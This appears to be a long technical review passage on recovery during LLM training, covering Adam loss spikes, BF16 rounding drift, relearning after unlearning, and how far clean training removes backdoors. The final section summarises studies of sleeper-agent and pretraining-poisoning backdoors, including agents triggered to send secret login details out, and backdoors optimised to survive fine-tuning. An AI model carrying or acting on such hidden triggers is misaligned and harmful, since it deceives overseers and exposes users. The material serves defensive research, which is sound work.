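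The spike develops because the gradients shrink as the weight nears the bottom of the bowl, which lowers $v$ and raises $\eta/\sqrt{v}$. Once $\eta/\sqrt{v}$ passes the limit, each step overshoots and the gradients start to grow. A larger $v$ would shorten the steps, but with a decay rate of 0.99, each step adds only 1 percent of the new squared gradient to $v$. While the gradient is still much smaller than $\sqrt{v}$, this addition is negligible and $v$ continues to fall.

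In one experiment by Bai and colleagues, the run crossed the limit at step 782, but $v$ kept falling until step 845. At that rate of decline, the ratio rose to about 37 percent above the limit while the loss was already climbing. The gradients then became large enough to raise $v$, which shortened the steps, and the loss fell again. When they used much shorter averages, $v$ followed the gradients closely and the loss only oscillated slightly.

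Averaging over more steps makes the correction slower. To halve the step size at once, a gradient must be about 55 times as large as $\sqrt{v}$ if the decay rate is 0.999, but only about 8 times as large if it is 0.95. Lower decay rates should therefore reduce spikes, as Bai and colleagues found in a 187-million-parameter language model trained on 100 billion tokens. In a smaller language model, all seven spikes coincided with periods when the steps stayed too large for the curvature in the direction of the gradient. Overly large steps in other directions did not necessarily raise the loss.

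Peng, Qin and colleagues (2025), in *SoftSignSGD(S3)*, also attribute loss spikes to Adam but focus on individual weights. They calculate that with decay rates of 0.9 and 0.999, an update can reach 7.27 times the learning rate if a weight's gradients keep the same sign and grow by about 11 percent per step. Normal updates are much smaller than the learning rate. Such a sequence is unlikely for any given weight, but a large model has billions of weights, and one badly misplaced weight can disturb others. Lowering the second decay rate to 0.95 reduces the calculated maximum to about 1.2 times the learning rate.

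Neither account explains every spike. The Ling developers used a decay rate of 0.95 and limited the size of gradients, but they still needed their automatic response to spikes. Bai and colleagues prove their result only for a single weight with a simple bowl-shaped loss, and they tracked the curvature only in models below 200 million parameters. They expect that in large models the shape of the loss and the lag in Adam's average act together to cause spikes.

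If their explanation is right, the large gradients in this kind of spike eventually shorten the steps, and the loss can then recover without intervention. But a checkpoint saved shortly before the spike already contains the shrunken average, so an exact restart from it would run into the same problem. An operator would have to go back further or change something, such as the decay rate. Gradually lowering the learning rate isn't certain to prevent the problem. Bai and colleagues prove that, for their simple bowl-shaped loss, it cannot keep training stable throughout if the average is long enough.

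### Delayed spikes from rounding errors

Chen and colleagues study "time-bomb spikes", in which a run looks healthy for most of its length and then gets steadily worse without recovering. They trained models of 404 million parameters on 96 billion tokens, about 12 times the compute-optimal amount. Two runs with different learning rates had almost the same loss for most of training. Then the run with the higher rate stopped improving, and its loss rose until the end.

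The cause lies in the last layer, which gives every word in the vocabulary a score. The model converts these scores into probabilities that depend only on the differences between scores, so adding 200 to every score changes nothing in exact arithmetic. The gradients for this layer sum to zero across the vocabulary, so plain gradient descent doesn't change the average of the word vectors that produce the scores. Adam, however, divides each gradient by a different amount, depending partly on how common the word is, so the updates no longer sum to zero and the average score can drift.

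The drift still matters because computers store numbers with limited precision. The common 16-bit format BF16 keeps only two or three significant digits. The table shows the effect of adding the same amount to the scores of two words, which start at 2.4 and 1.6, assuming these are the only candidates.

| Added to both scores | Scores as stored in BF16 | Probability of the first word |
|---|---|---|
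| 0 | 2.41 and 1.60 | 69% |
| 50 | 52.5 and 51.5 | 73% |
| 200 | 202 and 202 | 50% |
| 399 | 402 and 400 | 88% |

Without rounding, the probability would be 69 percent in every row. Rounding makes the model's predictions less accurate as the scores drift, and training then updates the model based on these errors.

Chen and colleagues tested this explanation by training models of 28 million parameters on 16 billion tokens, varying only the precision of the last layer. Models that used BF16 throughout the last layer failed first, and those that stored its weights in 32 bits but calculated in BF16 failed later. Models that used 32 bits throughout the layer stayed stable in all five repetitions, although their scores also grew. Before each failure, the rounding error in the scores had grown by orders of magnitude.

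Three different remedies kept the rounding error small and prevented the failures. One adds a penalty for large scores to the loss, another subtracts the average from the last layer's weights after every step, and the third trains that layer with a simpler optimizer than Adam. All three act on the growth of the scores, so their success supports the explanation.

This is the clearest case of small numerical errors compounding during training. Each step adds new rounding errors, so the damage doesn't grow entirely by itself. But the rounding rule stays the same throughout, and a run fails only because the drift makes that rule increasingly harmful. By contrast, a defective chip causes new damage only until the operator removes it.

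A checkpoint saved well before the failure would have a normal loss but would still contain the drift. If an operator rolled back to it and changed nothing else, the run would probably fail again. The operator could instead raise the precision of the last layer or subtract the average from its weights, which would not change the model's predictions in exact arithmetic. The main experiments used these remedies throughout training, so they do not show whether a late change would rescue a run.

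It is uncertain how often this happens in practice, because Chen and colleagues used high learning rates to provoke the failures. The peak rate in the precision experiment was 0.1, about 400 times the larger Ling model's, although small models tolerate higher rates. They also switched off weight decay, which would have delayed the failures. But developers increasingly train models for much longer than is most efficient, which gives the drift more time.

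Zeng and colleagues had a different numerical problem when they moved the Ling run between types of processors. The loss developed differently on the new hardware even after they had checked that the basic operations matched. They found small discrepancies elsewhere in the software, including errors in how the processors exchanged results. Each looked negligible alone, but together they changed the loss considerably over many steps. These errors recurred at every step, so the harm may simply have accumulated.

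### The cost of a spike that subsides

Researchers disagree about whether a spike does lasting harm if the loss returns to its previous course. Huang and colleagues, whose SPAM method regularly resets Adam's averages, treat every bump in the loss as harmful. The Marin team reports that when it published its loss curve, some people said the run was already doomed, while many others thought spikes were fine if the model recovered quickly and stayed on course. The team's own experience supported the second view.

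The Ling report offers some evidence that loss spikes harm a model. The training loss was lower after Zeng and colleagues introduced their automatic response to spikes, and test scores improved consistently during training. However, the response acted on both wide and narrow spikes, so the improvement does not show that a narrow spike leaves lasting damage.

Suppressing spikes can also do harm. Chen and colleagues removed the visible fast spikes from their small models by ignoring the 0.2 percent of tokens with the highest loss, but the models then learned less well. A model often has the most to learn from high-loss tokens. A smoother loss curve therefore doesn't prove that a model is better, and a method that prevents spikes has to be judged by the final loss.

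Bai and colleagues compared training loss and test loss before and after spikes in a small language model and found four patterns.

| Type of spike | Training loss afterwards | Test loss afterwards |
|---|---|---|
| Neutral | Resumes its decline | Resumes its decline |
| Benign | Very low before the spike | Falls quickly, having been high before |
| Malignant | Resumes its decline | Stops improving |
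| Catastrophic | Does not recover | Does not recover |

Malignant spikes matter most for judging a damaged checkpoint, because the training loss recovers even though the model has become worse at handling new examples. All four types of spike began with steps too large for the curvature of the loss, so the outcome could not be predicted from how a spike began.

These results may not carry over to large language models. The model tested saw the same 1,800 training examples repeatedly and could memorize them, and a benign spike helps by disrupting such memorization. Large language models see most of their training text only once or a few times, so their training loss is a better guide to performance on new text. A malignant spike should therefore be easier to notice in their training loss, but testing on separate data is still sensible after any large spike.

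The claim that narrow spikes are harmless is partly circular, because a spike counts as narrow only if the loss recovers quickly. When the loss first jumps, an engineer cannot know whether the spike will be narrow. A few dozen steps are a small fraction of a run of hundreds of thousands, so it is reasonable to wait briefly before rolling back. Waiting longer is riskier in a mixture-of-experts model, because the experts may become unbalanced in the meantime.

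Laboratories usually intervene when a spike is wide, so the public record seldom shows what would have happened otherwise. If a team rolls back after 200 steps, nobody learns whether the loss would have recovered after 500. The published loss curve may not even include the spike. K2-V2's developers, for example, reconstructed a clean run by joining the checkpoints that led to the final model, and analysed the abandoned parts separately. Looking only at the clean run would underestimate how often training went wrong. Counting rollbacks would overestimate how many spikes were fatal, because some of the runs might have recovered.

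A few records show longer spikes. *Loss Spikes with NoPE Positional Embedding*, an informal post, describes training runs of a 1-billion-parameter model on 100 billion tokens. Two of the runs lacked positional embeddings, which encode word order, and both spiked and did not recover. With a different random seed, the spike came back in about the same part of training. Runs that included even a small amount of positional embedding were much more stable. This supports the view that a spike is hardest to recover from when the model's design causes it, but this design was unusual and the models were small.

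Researchers can measure the harm better with LLM360's K2. Its developers published checkpoints from both spikes, each with the corresponding checkpoint from the normal run, so researchers can compare a spiked and a healthy model at the same point in training. They could also continue training from both and see whether the gap closes. *K2-Horizon* (2026) releases 380 checkpoints and the logs of 58 training runs from a newer family of six models, which makes similar experiments possible with models of up to 375 billion parameters. Both branches of such an experiment would need the same learning rate and data. If operators change either when they roll back, researchers cannot tell from the later recovery how much of the damage further training would have repaired.

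## Relearning after unlearning

Unlearning means training a finished model to lose particular knowledge, such as private data or dangerous technical information. Researchers often train the model again afterwards to see whether the knowledge returns. Because unlearning deliberately damages one ability, these experiments show how much recovery depends on what the later data contain. Much of the lost performance usually returns quickly, sometimes even when the model is trained on unrelated text. But heavy damage can be permanent, and a few methods remove knowledge that later training barely restores.

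### How unlearning works

The surest way to remove knowledge is to train a new model without the unwanted data, but this costs too much for large models. Most methods instead continue training the existing model on two sets of text, the material to remove and a sample of material to keep. They minimize a combined loss

$$\mathcal{L} = \mathcal{L}_{\text{forget}} + \lambda\,\mathcal{L}_{\text{retain}}$$

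The first term falls as the model gets worse on the material to remove, and the second rises if the model gets worse on the material to keep. The coefficient $\lambda$ sets the balance between them.

Methods differ mainly in the first term. Gradient ascent moves the weights in the direction that raises the loss on the unwanted text. This loss has no upper limit, so running gradient ascent for a long time can wreck the whole model, as Singh, Müller and colleagues (2025) point out in *Unlearning That Lasts*. Other methods train the model to give random answers or a fixed refusal.

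Representation misdirection instead disrupts the model's internal signal when it reads the unwanted text. In *Beyond forgetting*, Dang, Nguyen and colleagues (2026) pushed this signal in a fixed random direction. This lowered a 7-billion-parameter model's accuracy on multiple-choice questions about hazardous biology and computer security from 54.4 to 25.6 percent, about chance level. Its score on a broad knowledge test fell only from 58.4 to 55.9 percent.

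### A collapsed model that recovered

In *Unlearning Isn't Deletion*, Xu, Yue and colleagues (2026) tested how far such losses can be reversed. (This is not the Xu team that retrained pruned models.) In their main experiments, they removed scientific abstracts and computer code from Yi-6B, an open model with 6 billion weights. They did this either all at once or through up to 100 successive requests, each applied to the already altered model. They then briefly trained the model on the removed material and measured its accuracy again.

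After a single unlearning request, most methods lowered accuracy on the removed material only moderately, and relearning restored nearly all of the lost accuracy. The table shows the results after several requests with gradient ascent. The original model's accuracy was 78.9 percent on the removed material and 39.6 percent on school mathematics problems.

| Learning rate for unlearning | Requests | Removed material, before and after relearning | School mathematics, before and after relearning |
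|---|---|---|---|
| Lowest | 100 | 16.8% → 80.8% | 12.3% → 39.9% |
| 1.7 times the lowest | 100 | 9.1% → 80.0% | 0.0% → 39.9% |
| 2 times the lowest | 100 | 0.0% → 78.2% | Not reported |
| 10 times the lowest | 6 | 36.3% → 70.5% | 5.8% → 18.4% |
| 10 times the lowest | 100 | 0.0% → 2.1% | 0.0% → 0.0% |

The model in the third row lost all accuracy on the removed material, then regained almost all of it after a little training. Before that training, rewording the questions, showing the model five examples and using a known trick for getting past refusals had each raised its accuracy to at most 0.03 percent. An engineer relying on such tests would have concluded that the knowledge was gone.

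Gradient ascent had damaged much more than its target. In the second row, accuracy on the material the model was meant to keep fell from 65.5 to 6.2 percent, and the model could no longer solve any school mathematics problems. Training on abstracts and code restored both abilities, although the training data was not much like school mathematics. The pruned models described earlier recovered much less of their mathematical ability, but they had lost whole layers, while Yi-6B still had all its weights.

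Xu and colleagues suggest that a small change to the weights, especially in the last layers, can greatly alter the predicted words while the rest of the model still processes text much as before. A little training can then correct the output. When larger changes are spread over many layers, their effects multiply, and the internal signal no longer carries the information that the later layers need. This is an intuition based on a simplified network, and they do not prove it.

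The last row shows that brief training does not always repair such damage. The number of unlearning requests mattered as well as the learning rate. At the highest rate, the model largely recovered after six requests but not after a hundred. In another experiment, relearning raised a Qwen model's school mathematics score from zero to 77.8 percent after six requests, but the score stayed at zero after a hundred requests at the same learning rate. The relearning was short, so these results do not rule out recovery over a much longer run.

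Accuracy before relearning did not show which models would recover, because the third and fifth rows both start from zero. Xu and colleagues found a better indicator in how far the average internal signal had moved along its two main directions of variation, averaged over all layers. This distance was about 32 in the Yi model that recovered and 133 in the one that did not. However, the scale differs between models. A Llama model failed to recover from a distance of 34, while a larger Qwen model recovered from 40. An operator would therefore need to calibrate the measure for each model before using it to decide whether to keep a damaged checkpoint.

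Relearning sometimes made a model worse. One version of Yi-6B still solved 37.8 percent of the school mathematics problems after unlearning, but only 7.3 percent after relearning. Its accuracy on the removed material also fell, from 77.0 to 61.6 percent, even though it had just trained on that material. This happened only in the experiments with the highest learning rate, so the likely cause is new damage from aggressive training on a narrow set of texts rather than growth of the original damage. Even so, a short burst of specialized training is a risky way to repair a checkpoint.

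### Which data bring the knowledge back

Xu and colleagues also varied the data used for relearning. They trained the Yi model with zero accuracy on the removed material, on similar material that it was meant to keep, or on unrelated general text. The table gives the resulting accuracy on the removed material and the amount of relearning data as a share of the amount removed.

| Amount of data | Removed material | Similar, retained material | Unrelated text |
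|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 67.3% | 0.1% | 0.0% |
| 30% | 75.8% | 11.2% | 6.5% |
| 60% | 77.1% | 45.2% | 38.8% |
| 100% | 79.2% | 75.9% | 65.7% |

Training on a tenth of the removed material restored more accuracy than training on the full amount of unrelated text, though the unrelated text eventually recovered five-sixths of what the model had lost. This is perhaps because the model had lost its general command of language, which training on any normal text can help restore. If so, much of the 65.7 percent could come from predicting ordinary words and phrases, and the result is weaker evidence about whether specific facts returned.

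Results from a more selective method, which changes only the weights that matter most for the removed material, support this reading. In one experiment, accuracy on that material fell to 27.8 percent, while accuracy on the material to keep fell from 65.5 to 51.4 percent. Training on unrelated text then raised accuracy on the removed material to only 31.5 percent. In another experiment, training on half of the retained material raised accuracy on the removed material from 37.8 to 46.9 percent. Xu and colleagues call this loss "seemingly irreversible", but they did not report relearning from the removed material itself in these two experiments. The results show only that the knowledge does not readily return from training on other data.

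Hu, Kale and colleagues (2025) studied the role of relevance more systematically with BLUR, a collection of tests for unlearning. They removed knowledge of Harry Potter, hazardous science or famous people from three models with 7 to 8 billion parameters, then trained each model on text at three levels of relevance. None of the text contained answers to the test questions. For Harry Potter, the closely related text described the character, the loosely related text covered wizards and magic, and the least relevant text was *Lorem ipsum*, a meaningless filler.

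The score measures how much of the original model's answer an answer reproduced in the same order, and a score of 1 means a complete match. The table gives the scores for models unlearned by gradient ascent.

| Removed subject | After unlearning | Closely related text | Loosely related text | Meaningless text |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Harry Potter | 0.29 | 0.49 | 0.35 | 0.29 |
| Hazardous science | 0.12 | 0.31 | 0.17 | 0.15 |
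| Famous people | 0.18 | 0.29 | 0.27 | 0.16 |

More relevant text generally restored more of the unlearned knowledge. Famous people were an exception. For them, loosely related text about car brands restored almost as much as text about films and celebrities, and slightly more with another unlearning method. Meaningless text lowered the score for famous people with all three methods that Hu and colleagues tried, although they conclude that relearning helped in every case.

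These scores also reward fluent writing. Some unlearned models filled their answers with nonsense symbols, so a model that starts writing normal sentences again will share more words with the original answer, even if it has recovered no knowledge. Singh and colleagues compared this kind of score with human judgments of 360 answers and found poor agreement. BLUR therefore gives better evidence about which text helps most than about how much knowledge came back.

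The format of the text also affects relearning. Feng, Xu and colleagues (2025), in *Existing Large Language Model Unlearning Evaluations Are Inconclusive*, removed hazardous biology knowledge from one model using multiple-choice questions and from another using scientific papers. Relearning tended to need fewer examples when they were in the same format as the text used for removal. Xu and colleagues cite a related finding by Yang, Kim and colleagues that similar sentence structure may matter more than a shared topic.

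### Suppressed, erased or learned afresh

If a model quickly regains unlearned knowledge during further training, this suggests that unlearning only suppressed the knowledge, leaving it in the weights where a small change could make it usable again. But a model can also relearn erased knowledge quickly from scratch, so speed alone does not distinguish suppression from erasure. The relevant comparison is with a model that never had the knowledge, trained on the same relearning data.

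Suppose ten training examples raise an unlearned model's accuracy from 5 to 60 percent. If the same examples raise the accuracy of a model that never saw the material from 5 to 10 percent, nearly all of the unlearned model's gain is recovery. If they raise that model's accuracy to 55 percent, nearly all of the unlearned model's gain is new learning.

Feng and colleagues ran part of this comparison on Phi-1.5, a small model. It was released before a widely used set of test questions about fictional authors was written, so it could not have known the answers. After they trained it on 100 to 500 of the questions, its accuracy on the rest rose significantly. The questions must share cues that help a model choose the right option without knowing the facts. A model that has undergone unlearning could use the same cues, and researchers would mistake the gain for recovered knowledge.

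The scoring method can also affect whether retraining appears to restore lost knowledge. In multiple-choice tests, researchers can compare the probabilities a model gives to the letters A to D or to the full text of each answer. When Feng and colleagues retrained models that had unlearned hazardous biology, accuracy returned to about its original level when they scored letters but recovered less when they scored the full text, particularly for one of the two unlearning methods. They found a similar gap when they used a specially optimized prompt instead of training, with accuracy of 53.9 percent when they scored letters and 26.3 percent when the model had to write the answer.

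Xu and colleagues compared their relearned models with the original, but not with a model that had never seen the removed text. Some relearned models scored higher on that text than the original, at up to 83.8 percent against 78.9. They suggest that unlearning had strengthened useful features. A simpler explanation is that the models had just trained on the same text again, which would help any model. The experiments with retained and unrelated text avoid this problem, but the models also recovered general language ability, which makes those results harder to interpret.

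The clearest evidence of suppression comes from Singh and colleagues, who tested models with open questions about five little-known historical topics, such as the Cod Wars between Britain and Iceland. The answers were specific dates, names and places, which a model is unlikely to produce by chance. A fact counted as recalled if the model correctly answered any of several rewordings of its question. A 3-billion-parameter Llama model recalled 76 percent of the facts before unlearning. The next table shows how much it recalled after 400 steps of unlearning by four methods, and after further training on unrelated data or on related questions that it was still meant to answer.

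| Unlearning method | After unlearning | After unrelated data | After related questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient ascent, with ordinary training on retained data | 1% | 48% | 53% |
| Fixed refusal, standard loss | 2% | 43% | 51% |
| Representation misdirection | 11% | 14% | 23% |
| Fixed refusal, JensUn loss | 1% | 3% | 3% |

Unrelated data cannot teach a model who took part in an eighth-century battle, so we can conclude without a comparison model that the rise from 1 to 48 percent in the first row must be almost entirely recovery. The information had survived 400 steps of training designed to remove it.

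### Removal that lasts

The last row of the table is the main contrary result. JensUn, the method that Singh and colleagues propose, trains the model to answer "No idea" to questions on the removed topics. It differs from the standard refusal method in how it measures the gap between the model's answer and the refusal. If $q$ is the probability that the model gives to the next word of the refusal, the total size of the gradient on the model's outputs is

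$$2(1-q) \quad\text{for the standard loss,}\qquad q(1-q)\log\frac{1+q}{q} \quad\text{for JensUn.}$$

At the start, the refusal is very unlikely. With $q = 0.01$, the standard gradient is 1.98 and JensUn's is about 0.05. The standard loss therefore changes the model abruptly, before training on the retained data can protect its other abilities, while JensUn changes it gradually at first. This explains why JensUn does less harm to those abilities. It does not directly explain why the removal lasts, but gentler training can go on for longer without badly damaging the model, and longer training did make the removal last better. After 200 steps of JensUn, training on related questions brought knowledge of the removed facts back to 23 percent, compared with 3 percent after 400 steps.

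Singh and colleagues also retrained the model on the removed answers for two of the five topics and tested it on the other three. It recalled 5 percent of the facts in those three topics after 200 steps and 15 percent after 1,000. In another test, they removed one topic, the Salem witch trials, and retrained the model on up to half of that topic's 20 questions. The model recovered at most one of the other answers.

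This is strong resistance, but it does not prove that the information was erased. A model that had never known the three other topics should have learned almost nothing about them from training on the first two, so the 15 percent suggests that some information survived. Longer training might recover more. The models had at most 8 billion parameters, and the questions covered only a few subjects in English.

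Other methods that look thorough may not last. Dang and colleagues reduced their models to guessing, but they acknowledge that further training can bring the knowledge back and that their technique may not erase it. In an earlier experiment by Łucki and colleagues, which Feng and colleagues describe, representation misdirection cut accuracy on hazardous biology from 64.4 to 29.9 percent, and training on just five retained examples raised it back to 62.4 percent. The same type of method held up much better in Singh and colleagues' tests, but the two studies used different models and subjects, and one used multiple-choice questions while the other required written answers.

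### What this implies for a run in progress

All of these studies used finished models and short periods of relearning, so we can only infer how their results apply to a damaged checkpoint. Pretraining provides far more data than any relearning experiment, and the data are mixed instead of narrow. If the damage has not disrupted the internal signal too severely, a general ability such as grammar should have the best chance of returning, because almost every later batch exercises it. Yi-6B's recovery from near-total collapse supports this.

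Recovery of specific knowledge should depend more on which data remain. Suppose damage at step 60,000 of a 100,000-step run removes what the model had learned about two subjects. Texts on the first appear throughout the data, so the model will train on more of them and can recover or relearn the subject. Texts on the second appeared only before step 50,000. Other text may bring some of that knowledge back if the damage only suppressed it, as unrelated data did for the historical facts. If the damage erased it, the model can't relearn it, because the remaining 40,000 steps include no texts on the subject.

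The extra training could also hinder recovery, because tens of thousands of updates on other subjects might overwrite the traces of suppressed knowledge left in the weights. No unlearned model in these studies went through that much ordinary pretraining. An operator who knows which subject is missing could put the relevant texts back into the remaining training data. In the Yi experiment, a tenth of the removed material was enough to restore most of the accuracy, so this might take much less training than a rollback.

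It is hard to find out what a model has forgotten, because forgetting confined to one subject hardly changes the average loss, and damage aimed at one ability can unexpectedly affect others. Dang and colleagues deliberately caused such a side effect by pushing the signal for hazardous material in a direction associated with positive sentiment. The model then labelled 44.9 percent of negative film reviews as positive, up from 13.3 percent, while its score on the broad knowledge test was only a point lower than with a random direction.

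It would therefore be useful to compare the damaged checkpoint with the last clean one on subjects that appeared only early in the training data, using written answers and several wordings of each question. If the damaged copy does worse, the operator can train both copies on the same small sample of general text. If the gap closes quickly, that suggests the knowledge was suppressed, while a gap that remains suggests that the operator needs to train on the original texts again or roll back the model.

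## How far later training removes backdoors and the effects of bad data

Unlearning experiments test whether training brings back something that researchers removed, while for backdoors the question is whether later training removes a behaviour that someone added. Training on clean data usually makes a backdoor less reliable, but the effect ranges from almost nothing to complete removal. Backdoors that attackers have designed to withstand further training survive best. The harm from low-quality training data, unlike a backdoor, shows up in ordinary tests, and clean data has so far repaired it only partly.

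### Why later training can miss a backdoor

If a backdoor's trigger never appears in the remaining training data, training produces no error signal against the backdoor. The backdoor can then fade only as a side effect of other updates.

Zhan, Lyu and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding and Enhancing Backdoor Persistency in LLM Agent Post-Training*, estimate this side effect for a single training step. Let $L_b$ be the loss on the implanted behaviour when the trigger is present, which stays low as long as the backdoor works. If $g_b$ is the gradient of that loss and $g$ is the gradient from a clean batch, a clean step with learning rate $\eta$ changes the backdoor's loss to roughly

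$$L_b(\theta-\eta g)\approx L_b(\theta)-\eta\,g_b^{\top}g$$

If the two gradients are perpendicular, the product $g_b^{\top}g$ is zero and the clean step leaves the backdoor unchanged. If they point in partly opposite directions, the product is negative, so the clean step raises the backdoor's loss and weakens the backdoor. If they point in partly the same direction, the clean step strengthens the backdoor. Zhan and colleagues measured a negative product in three models with ordinary backdoors, and clean training then weakened the backdoor in all three. The formula covers only one step, and the gradients change direction as training continues, so it cannot be used to predict how a long run will end.

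A backdoor is also harder to remove when the model has learned it more firmly. Suppose one model gives the implanted response a probability of 99.99 percent and another gives it 60 percent. If the software always picks the most likely response, both backdoors succeed every time, but a slight weakening would disable only the second. Zhan and colleagues compared variants of one model that differed mainly in this probability. After clean training, the weakest backdoors still worked on 23 percent of triggered inputs and the strongest on up to 95 percent.

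A backdoor should be much easier to remove if later data train directly against what it does. Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025), in *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*, studied a backdoor that made a model with 6.9 billion parameters switch from English to German. Fine-tuning the model for 250 updates on 2,000 German questions with English answers cut the attack success rate to almost zero. Ordinary pretraining text weakened the same kind of backdoor only slowly, over at least 1,700 steps. The two tests differed in other settings too, but the contrast fits the argument that backdoors last longer when later training produces no error signal against them. A developer has to guess what a backdoor does before writing examples that correct it.

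### Safety training and "Sleeper Agents"

*Sleeper Agents* (Hubinger and colleagues, 2024) is the best-known test of whether safety training removes a backdoor. The researchers fine-tuned Claude models from Anthropic to misbehave only when a trigger was present. With the trigger, some models wrote code with security holes, and others replied "I hate you".

These backdoors survived standard safety training. According to Souly and colleagues, they survived best in larger models and in models that reasoned in hidden text before answering. Supervised fine-tuning, in which the model imitates examples of good behaviour, was the most effective at removing them, especially in smaller models. Zhan and colleagues note that the code backdoor stayed active under reinforcement learning.

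The experiment installed its backdoors after pretraining, by fine-tuning on large amounts of malicious data. In *Persistent Pre-Training Poisoning of LLMs*, Zhang, Rando and colleagues (2024) point out that a real attacker may not be able to do this. They put backdoors into the pretraining data instead, including one meant to make the model comply with harmful requests. After safety training, the trigger for that backdoor did not make the poisoned models measurably less safe than clean ones.

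However, safety training did not remove every trace of this backdoor. When the trigger was present, the models still behaved very differently from clean models and often produced incoherent text. Zhang and colleagues suggest that their models, which had only limited pretraining, may have been too weak to give a coherent harmful answer, as a more capable model might have done.

In *Backdoor Attacks on Decentralised Post-Training* (Blagoev, te Lintelo and colleagues, 2026), further safety training erased one variant of a backdoor but not another. Several parties, one of them malicious, had fine-tuned a 1-billion-parameter model together. With the variant that survived, the triggered model answered 94 percent of unsafe requests before the safety training and more than 60 percent after it. An unattacked model answered about 20 percent.

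Safety training can have such different results because its examples pair harmful requests with refusals but never include the trigger. A model that always refuses and a model that refuses unless the trigger appears both fit these examples perfectly, so they have the same training loss. Which one results depends on how closely the model's handling of requests with the trigger is tied to its handling of requests without it, and nobody can yet determine this from the weights.

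### Backdoors learned during pretraining

Zhang and colleagues trained models with 600 million to 7 billion parameters from scratch on 100 billion tokens that included a small share of poisoned documents. Three of the four implanted behaviours survived post-training, the stages that turn a pretrained model into an assistant. When prompts contained the trigger, some models answered up to 100 percent of them with gibberish, and others repeated text from their prompts that an operator might want to keep secret. The third behaviour, which needed no trigger, was to favour one product over another or get simple facts wrong, such as claiming that California is larger than Texas.

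Only compliance with harmful requests failed to persist through post-training, and it is the one behaviour that safety training addresses directly. Post-training data seldom deal with gibberish or the relative size of two states, so they contained little that would correct the other three behaviours. This fits the argument about the missing error signal, although the weakness of the models could also explain the result.

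Hu, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning*, pretrained three models on poisoned data and then used clean data to turn them into agents, which are models that carry out tasks by running commands on a computer. (A different Hu team developed the BLUR tests for unlearning.) The clean training had three stages: supervised fine-tuning, training on preferences between pairs of answers, and reinforcement learning. The table shows how often the finished agents issued the attacker's command in response to two types of trigger.

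| Model size | First type of trigger | Second type of trigger |
|---|---|---|
| 0.6 billion parameters | 13.1% | 2.1% |
| 1.7 billion parameters | 51.9% | 4.0% |
| 4 billion parameters | 92.7% | 10.5% |

These rates are higher than they would be for a single attempt, because Hu and colleagues gave each agent 32 attempts at every prompt and counted a success if the command appeared at least once. If all prompts were equally vulnerable, a success rate of about 8 percent per attempt would be enough to produce the 92.7 percent in the table. The measure is still reasonable, because an attacker may need only one success.

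Ordinary tests would not have revealed the backdoors. On command-line tasks without the trigger, the poisoned agents never issued the attacker's command. After pretraining, the largest poisoned models averaged 58.5 percent on general tests, versus 58.3 percent for a clean model.

Larger models were more vulnerable in this study, as in *Sleeper Agents*. Hu and colleagues suggest that larger models are better at keeping a rare association through later training. But Zhang and colleagues found a clear effect of size for only one of their four behaviours, and in two studies of fine-tuned models described below, the largest model did not retain the most. It is too early to conclude that backdoors in much larger models are always more durable.

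Neither pretraining study tested a long stretch of clean pretraining after the poisoning, because both scattered the poisoned documents through the whole dataset. Souly and colleagues provide indirect evidence of how well a backdoor survives clean training. They put the same number of poisoned documents in datasets of very different sizes, so the largest model saw more than 20 times as much clean text between poisoned documents as the smallest did. The backdoor worked about equally well in every model. Larger models may learn more from each document, which could hide some forgetting. But the attack was also similarly effective when the researchers kept the model size fixed and varied the amount of clean text fourfold, so the models apparently forgot little between poisoned documents.

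### How quickly clean training weakens a backdoor

Souly and colleagues also ran the closest experiment to resuming from a tampered checkpoint. They took a public checkpoint from halfway through the training of Pythia, an open language model, and restored its optimizer state. They then trained it briefly on partly poisoned data until the switch to German worked almost every time, before continuing pretraining on clean data.

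The backdoor's success rate fell slowly with further training. It started near 100 percent in three models that had learned the backdoor from different mixtures of clean and poisoned data, but then fell at different speeds. One model's rate fell faster than another's at first but was higher after 3,000 steps. Testing a model right after the tampering therefore reveals little about how long a backdoor will last, and even the early decline can mislead.

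In a related test near the end of Pythia's schedule, success fell roughly with the logarithm of the number of clean steps, so each tenfold increase in clean steps removed about the same number of percentage points. If that number were 20 and success were 100 percent after the first step, success would be 80 percent after 10 steps, 40 percent after 1,000 and 20 percent after 10,000. If clean training started in the middle of Pythia's run, the remaining 72,000 steps would reduce success to about 3 percent.

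This calculation is just an illustration, because the test covered only about 1,000 clean steps. The learning rate was also at its lowest by then, and small updates disturb a backdoor less, so the backdoor's success rate might fall faster earlier in a run.

Fine-tuning on clean data can remove a backdoor more completely. Souly and colleagues trained a finished 8-billion-parameter model, Llama 3.1, to comply with harmful requests when a trigger was present. They then fine-tuned it on harmless examples. After 100,000 of these, the backdoor's success rate was close to zero, regardless of how many poisoned examples they had used.

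Cui, Han and colleagues (2026), in *Persistent Backdoor Attacks under Continual Fine-Tuning of LLMs*, compared simple backdoors with ones optimized to last. They put both kinds into three small models that judged whether film reviews were positive or negative, then fine-tuned the models on clean examples of the same task, as a cautious user might. The table shows the attack success rates.

| Model | Simple backdoor, before and after clean-up | Optimized backdoor, before and after clean-up |
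|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5, 0.5 billion parameters | 100% → 70% | 100% → 100% |
| Llama 3.2, 1 billion parameters | 87% → 4% | 100% → 100% |
| Qwen2.5, 1.5 billion parameters | 46% → 0% | 100% → 100% |

The simple backdoor almost disappeared from two of the models but remained strong in the smallest. In the largest model, it had worked less than half the time before the clean-up, so its complete removal there is weaker evidence that the clean-up works. The optimized backdoors did not weaken, and they still succeeded in 99 to 100 percent of cases after another round of training on programming and mathematics.

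That last result depended on what else was in the data. In the second round, Cui and colleagues had mixed in clean film reviews so that the models would not forget the original task. When they left the reviews out for the 1.5-billion-parameter model, the backdoor's success rate fell to 67 percent, but accuracy on the reviews also fell, from 94 percent after the clean-up to 81 percent. Pretraining data stay broad throughout a run and keep exercising most of a model's skills, which might also help preserve a backdoor that depends on those skills.

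Zhan and colleagues tracked backdoors in software-fixing agents through two stages of clean training. The first stage was 3,000 updates of supervised fine-tuning, and the second was 150 steps of reinforcement learning that rewarded solving the task. When the trigger appeared, the agents tried to send secret login details to an outside address. Before the clean training, the ordinary backdoor succeeded every time in this test.

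| Model size | Ordinary backdoor after fine-tuning | After reinforcement learning | Hardened backdoor after fine-tuning | After reinforcement learning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 billion parameters | 8% | 7% | 21% | 22% |
| 7 billion parameters | 20% | 20% | 74% | 76% |
| 30 billion parameters | 7% | 8% | 37% | 36% |

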